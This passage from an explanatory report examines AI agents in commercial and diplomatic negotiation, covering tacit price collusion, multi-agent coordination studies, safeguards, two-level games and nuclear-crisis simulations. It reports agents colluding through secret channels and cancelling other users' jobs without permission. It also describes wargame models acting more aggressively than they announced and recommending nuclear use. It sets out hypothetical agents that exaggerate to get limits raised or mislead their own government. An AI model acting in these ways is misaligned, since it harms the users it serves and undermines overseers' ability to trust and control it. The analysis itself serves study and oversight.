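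Competition law already covers the easier case, in which two companies' agents agree on a minimum price in private messages. The messages are strong evidence of an illegal agreement, and Jain and Kiran cite a March 2024 statement in which two US agencies said that hotels can't use algorithms to get around the law. But American and EU law generally require some form of coordination, and a seller that only follows its rivals' public prices is usually acting legally. Agents that keep prices high by watching rivals' listed prices may therefore harm customers without breaking the law. Jain and Kiran propose that companies test pricing agents in simulated markets before using them, and disclose the agents' instructions.

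Messages can also suggest more collusion than takes place. In *COLOSSEUM*, Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026) gave pairs of agents a secret channel during tasks they shared with a larger group. Most of the 19 models showed some tendency to collude without being told to. But agents often planned to collude and then didn't act on the plan. An auditor therefore needs to check both messages and prices.

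### When every user has an agent

Agents can also fail their principals when nobody is trying to take advantage of anyone. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, tested 77 situations in which users' requests competed for something limited, such as a computing budget or a clinic's appointments. They compared a single agent that served all the users with a team in which each user had their own agent and the agents could send messages. These are the average results for two Claude models:

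| Task | Opus 5, one agent for all | Opus 5, one agent each | Sonnet 5, one agent for all | Sonnet 5, one agent each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing a computing budget | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Merging code before a deadline | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Booking urgent patients | 84% | 71% | 74% | 65% |

The first two rows show the share of the best possible value that the agents achieved. The third shows how often an urgent patient got an appointment in time and the patient who gave up the slot got a new one.

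The causes varied. In the largest groups sharing a budget, most agents never did anything. The GPT and Qwen agents often cancelled or shrank other users' jobs without permission, which usually raised the group's total but would annoy the users who lost their work. In group orders for food or travel, one user had a special request, such as wanting only a side dish. The agent placing the order had almost always been sent the request, but had the message in view only about half to two-thirds of the time.

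Simple fixes helped. When Paliskara and colleagues reran orders that had gone wrong, Opus 5 teams honoured the request 46% of the time. Blocking the checkout until the agent had read its messages raised this to 73%. In the clinic, clearer instructions about when to book raised Opus 5's success rate from 71% to 95%. The single agent's rate was 84%, but it might also have improved with the same instructions.

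Using one agent for everyone isn't always an option. An agent that represents both the buyer and the seller of a machine would know both limits and could settle at 80 immediately, but neither side could rely on it to put their interests first. A single agent works better when users mainly need to coordinate, as the clinic's patients did.

Groups of agents can also do badly because the agents are too alike. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes groups of nine agents choosing where to send requests. Gemini groups completed an average of 5.0 of eight jobs normally, 5.5 when every agent saw the same number in its instructions, and 7.3 when each saw a different number, which gave the agents a way to make different choices. Shoppers' agents that run on the same model could have the same problem if they all pursue the same bargain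 at once.

### Safeguards for weak and strong agents

Many safeguards are worthwhile even if agents have no general strategic capability. An agent that can't plan beyond its next message can still reveal a price floor, buy the wrong thing or copy a rival's prices. A company should therefore enforce its limits in code, hide its reservation price from the model and keep a record of what it authorised. Pactum says it logs every offer and passes anything outside the client's limits to the client's staff. Consumers need similar protection and a simple way to cancel a mistaken purchase.

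Other precautions depend on how general the skill is. If it is narrow, a company should test its agent separately on each kind of deal. Practice at haggling made some small models worse at negotiating job offers, so a good record of buying office supplies wouldn't justify letting an agent negotiate salaries.

If the skill is general, an agent may find unanticipated ways around its limits. It could keep to its price limit but promise a supplier more orders next year, or persuade the company it represents to raise the limit by exaggerating how close the talks are to collapse. Code that checks only the price would catch neither. The people approving large deals would need some information that hadn't passed through the agent, such as the supplier's own account of the offer. The company would also need to repeat its tests whenever it adopted a more capable model.

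## Using AI agents in negotiations between governments

Governments use AI mostly to prepare for talks, while people still make the offers and sign the deals. Most of the evidence on how well an AI agent would bargain for a country therefore comes from simulations.

### What governments use AI for

AI agents' best documented use in these negotiations is preparation. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, built a tool called Strategic Headwinds to help shape talks on ending the war in Ukraine. KIOS's *Is AI the future of America's foreign policy?* (2025) says the Pentagon funds the lab behind it. According to UNIAN's *Моделі ШІ можуть допомогти Україні та РФ укласти мирну угоду*, the tool draws on 374 peace agreements. A user enters their priorities, and the tool drafts a deal and estimates how acceptable each side would find the terms. Past agreements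 may be a poor guide to what Russia or Ukraine would accept, because wars differ so much.

Kirill Dmitriev, a Russian presidential envoy, said in November 2026 that a negotiator can show an AI a draft agreement and ask how the draft could better reflect Russia's position (TASS's *AI assists in preparing for talks*). He didn't say whether he had done this himself (Defence24's *Russia aims to become an AI superpower*). In the United States, a State Department initiative led to a training bot that turns diplomats' oral histories into negotiating advice, which is still in testing (ADST's *Negot[AI]tor*).

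In *AI-Powered Diplomacy*, Slunkin (2025) proposes building a virtual twin of a foreign negotiator. After thousands of simulated talks, the software might estimate that a certain concession makes a deal 34% more likely. Nobody could check such a precise figure by rerunning the real talks without the concession.

The US military's research agency, DARPA, has also funded work on AI for negotiations that involve deception, using the board game Diplomacy (University of Maryland's *ALLAN*). The work's value to real diplomats depends on how much of it carries over from the game.

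There are fewer examples of AI advising people during talks. In July 2025, negotiators from nine African countries met in Bonn and used AI to set priorities and combine their views in real time. The World Economic Forum's *How AI helps diplomats scale inclusion in global climate negotiations* (2025) reports a 60% cut in coordination time, but the heads of the company that supplied the tool wrote the article. The negotiators were also coordinating with allies, which is easier than facing opponents. Humanitarian negotiators have begun experimenting with language models, according to the DtAK lab's *AI + Negotiation*.

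The closest example to AI mediation is from Libya, where the United Nations used a platform called Remesh in late 2020 to collect and analyse the views of thousands of citizens during the peace process (Vaswani, in *AI can’t broker peace*). This is more like an opinion survey than mediation, although it could help a human mediator see which terms the public would tolerate.

None of these examples involves an AI agent with authority to commit a government to an agreement. A government might keep such an arrangement secret, at least at first. Governments seem more likely to start with routine public purchasing than with treaties, because companies already let software settle similar contracts.

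### Bargaining at two tables

A company's agent usually has one principal, but a government's negotiator also has to win approval at home. Putnam (1988), in *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, calls this a two-level game. At the first level, negotiators reach a tentative deal, and at the second, people in each country decide whether to accept it. They may decide by a vote in parliament or informally, as when trade unions refuse to cooperate with spending cuts their government has promised a lender.

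A country's win-set is Putnam's term for the deals that would win approval at home. A deal can succeed only if it lies in both countries' win-sets. Before the Falklands War, Britain and Argentina reached several tentative agreements, but one government or the other rejected each for domestic reasons.

Suppose countries A and B are negotiating a trade treaty, and B's parliament will approve either of the deals below. A's parliament has 100 members, and a treaty needs 67 votes. The government has 45 members, a farmers' party has 30 and a fishing party has 25.

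| Deal | Gain to A's government | Gain to B's government | Votes in A's parliament |
|---|---|---|---|
| A opens its farm and fish markets at once | 30 | 30 | 45 |
| A opens its fish market at once and its farm market over ten years | 24 | 24 | 75 |

Both delegations prefer the first deal, but it fails and nobody gains anything. The second passes because the farmers' party can accept a slow change.

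In practice, negotiators can't be sure how a vote will go, so they should compare

chance of approval × gain if approved

If the second deal has a 90% chance of approval, its expected gain is 21.6. The first deal is better only if its chance of approval is above 72% (21.6/30).

To avoid the failed vote, an agent would need to know who can block a treaty, how strongly they object and what would change their minds. It would need the same information about B. An agent that only maximised the kind of points used in the PieArena business cases would choose the first deal unless the points took account of the vote. The game Diplomacy doesn't test this either, since players answer to nobody at home. Teachers at MIT have built bots that play domestic stakeholders for students practising negotiation (MIT GradEL's *GradEL Lecturer Presents at Harvard-MIT Summit on AI and Negotiation*). Researchers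 could use similar bots to test whether agents consult their own side before agreeing.

A government with a small win-set, meaning that few possible deals would be accepted at home, is less likely to reach a deal but can get better terms. During the Panama Canal negotiations, American officials repeatedly warned that at least 67 senators would have to accept the treaty. A's agent could similarly gain by exaggerating the farmers' opposition, as long as B doesn't conclude that a deal is impossible.

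Putnam also distinguishes breaking a promise on purpose from "involuntary defection", in which a negotiator can't get a promised deal approved. The other side may struggle to tell these apart, so an agent that misjudged whether parliament would approve a deal could damage its country's reputation for honesty.

Sometimes a leader wants foreign pressure. Before the 1978 Bonn summit, the German chancellor, Helmut Schmidt, privately favoured an economic stimulus that he couldn't easily get past opponents at home. He pretended to be reluctant and let other governments push him into it. An agent that believed his reluctance was real might have offered him far more than he needed.

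### Language models in the role of states

In an early experiment, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues put models in charge of invented nations (*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, 2024). According to a summary in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), most of the models escalated, often suddenly, and in rare cases an arms race ended in nuclear use. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* also describes a wargame about a US–China crisis in which models could be more aggressive than human national security experts. Developers have long since replaced the models used in both experiments.

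Payne's simulated nuclear crises used GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash in 21 games totalling 329 turns. Each turn, both leaders announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from that intention. Neither saw the other's choice before making its own.

Claude did what it had announced in 84% of its low-level actions, but 70% of its more aggressive, mid-level actions went further than announced. Payne sees this as a strategy of building trust and then exploiting it. However, the turns behind these percentages are grouped by what Claude did rather than by what it announced. If its actions had varied at random around its announcements, the more aggressive ones would still mostly have exceeded what it announced, so the pattern is weaker evidence of a plan than it seems.

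Payne reports tactical nuclear use in 95% of the games. All-out nuclear war happened three times, twice because a random accident built into the simulation turned a lesser nuclear move into a full attack. Opponents backed down after only 25% of nuclear-level actions. The models never chose any of the eight concessions available to them, which ranged from a minimal one to complete surrender.

One objection is that the simulation encouraged dramatic play. The instructions described one leader as cunning, dramatic and unpredictable, and the other as anxious to look strong. Gemini wrote that its "intuitive with bravado" style was a deliberate tool, but the quoted phrase came from the leader's profile. The scoring also favoured aggression. Whichever side escalated further gained territory, and a large enough lead in territory won the game. Refusing to make concessions may have been good play under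 these rules.

Payne replies that the three models behaved very differently with the same instructions, and that each kept its own style whichever side it played. This is good evidence that the instructions didn't fully determine the models' behaviour. But every game used similar leaders and the same scoring, so the comparison can't show how aggressive the models would have been with different leaders and scoring. A better test would use bland leaders and subtract points for a country's own losses.

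In a less dramatic test, Jensen and colleagues asked eight models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which action from a short list a real country should take. They wrote 151 scenarios, varied the country and some of the wording, and asked every question five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. In crisis scenarios, every model recommended using nuclear weapons less than 2% of the time, but recommended nuclear threats 8% to 22% of the time, depending on the model.

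GPT-5.2 took part in both experiments, and in Payne's games with a deadline it crossed the threshold for nuclear use every time. A game offers more chances to do so than a single question. If a model had a 2% chance of using nuclear weapons on each of 11 turns, about the average length of those games, the chance that it would do so at least once would be

1 − 0.98¹¹ ≈ 20%

This is still far below 100%, so the rules of the game or the pressure of losing probably made a large difference. Jensen and colleagues added pressure by stating that the country's survival was at stake and raising the option of a strategic nuclear strike. GPT-5.2 then recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons only 4.2 percentage points more often.

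The most worrying result for anyone seeking advice is that the models often changed their answers when asked the same question again. All five answers to the same crisis question agreed only 43% of the time. For 24% of the questions, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others.

The models' advice also varied by country. They recommended nuclear threats or use in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. An earlier CSIS test, *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (2025), seemed to show a different pattern. KIOS reports that the models in that test tended to give more aggressive advice to the United States, Britain and France, and to recommend de-escalation to Russia and China. GPT-4o and Claude chose force in fewer than 17% of the test's scenarios, while some other models did so in up to 45%. The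 two tests used different questions and models, so a government can't assume that a bias found in one will appear in the other.

Neither CSIS test measured bargaining skill. In the newer test's arms control questions, for example, models could only cooperate or refuse, and two of them refused about 70% of the time. When the researchers added "None of the above" to a sample of these questions, models chose it in 14 of 24 answers, and all 14 answers proposed cooperating on certain conditions. Negotiators normally set conditions, so the high refusal rates may reflect the lack of that option.

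### The case for letting agents negotiate

Slunkin writes that the time diplomats have to assess a crisis has shrunk from weeks or days to hours and sometimes minutes. An AI agent could answer a proposal at once. Mark Freeman, who runs a Spanish institute for conflict resolution, tells KIOS that quick framework agreements and limited ceasefires can work better than long talks that try to settle everything. But an agent can't make a parliament vote sooner, and speed can be dangerous in a crisis. In Payne's simulation, a country never learned that its opponent's escalation had been an accident, whereas real governments can ask each other whether an escalation was deliberate if they have time.

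Agents could also handle many issues at once. According to the World Economic Forum article, climate talks can have over 120 agenda items and 100,000 pages of material. Even ten issues with three options each allow 3¹⁰, or 59,049, possible packages, far more than a delegation can discuss. An agent could search them for deals that suit both sides. It wouldn't need authority to sign anything, but it would need to know how much the government values each item, and a trade ministry and an environment ministry may value the same item differently.

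The strongest argument for delegation is that agents could help small states follow more of a negotiation. A country with three diplomats can't follow eight meetings at once, while a large country can send someone to each. Agents could attend the rest or at least report on them. But large countries will have agents too, and probably better ones, so small states could end up like the people with weaker agents in Anthropic's office market. A small state might do better to use AI to prepare and to coordinate with its allies, as the African negotiators did.

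### The case against

A treaty can bind a country for decades, and the public expects someone to answer for it. Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, who built an AI tool to organise his speeches and papers, said, "You can delegate work, but you cannot delegate accountability." Ministers are already accountable for details that officials negotiated without them, but an official can usually explain a decision, whereas a model may give a different answer when asked again. A government could limit the agent to proposing a text and require a person to approve it. The other side would then know that the agent couldn't give final agreement, as is the case with most human negotiators.

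Secrecy is a harder problem. A company can hide its lowest price from the language model and have fixed code enforce it. In the trade treaty above, the limit depends on which combinations of terms the farmers' party would accept, so it isn't a single number. The agent needs this information to look for a deal that would pass, but it might reveal it.

A government could keep its negotiating limit in a separate program that tells the agent only whether a proposal is acceptable. But the other side could still learn the limit by making a series of non-binding proposals. If the limit is a quota between 1 and 100 and the agent's reactions reveal whether each proposal is acceptable, seven well-chosen proposals are enough to find it, because each reaction can halve the range. The agent would need to refuse to react to some proposals, as a careful diplomat does.

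Many governments would also depend on a foreign company's model. The company, or its government, might gain access to their plans and could change or withdraw the model during the talks. Dmitriev recommends Russian models, but few countries can build their own. The African negotiators' tool in Bonn relied on OpenAI's models. A government can reduce the risk by running a downloadable model on its own computers. That protects its drafts but doesn't remove any bias from the model's training. Jensen and colleagues cite an evaluation based on UN Security Council records in which models generally favoured Western nations and disfavoured Russia.

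Agents may also make their worst mistakes under pressure. In one of Payne's games, Claude was close to total victory on turn 11 of 12. GPT-5.2 had failed to carry out an earlier nuclear threat, and Claude took this as a sign of weakening resolve and expected only a nuclear demonstration. Instead, GPT-5.2 threatened a strategic strike and won. People make such mistakes too, so a fair comparison would test human experts in the same positions. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said that humans will stay in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, but a model could still influence the advice those humans receive.

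### Which concerns grow with capability

Several of these problems come from too little strategic capability. An agent that forgets the vote at home, reveals its limits or misreads a desperate rival would do less harm if it were better at reasoning about others. But better reasoning wouldn't necessarily make its advice more cautious. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the most consistent answers in Jensen and colleagues' crisis scenarios and recommended nuclear use most often.

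Someone needs to be accountable however capable the agent is, although ministers may find it harder to overrule an agent that is usually right. Governments are likely to become more dependent on suppliers as agents improve, because a ministry that relies on a very good agent may stop training its own negotiators.

The danger that most clearly grows with an agent's capability is that it could manipulate its own government. Human negotiators already do something like this. Before the Bonn summit, American officials who wanted a tougher energy policy occasionally invited foreign governments to put more pressure on the United States. An agent that carried all the messages between its own government and the foreign negotiators could mislead each side about what the other would accept. A weak agent would probably get caught, but a capable one could work out what each minister was likely to believe.

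Ministers could check on the agent by sending diplomats to some of the meetings. That would use some of the staff time the agent was supposed to save, and small states have the least to spare.
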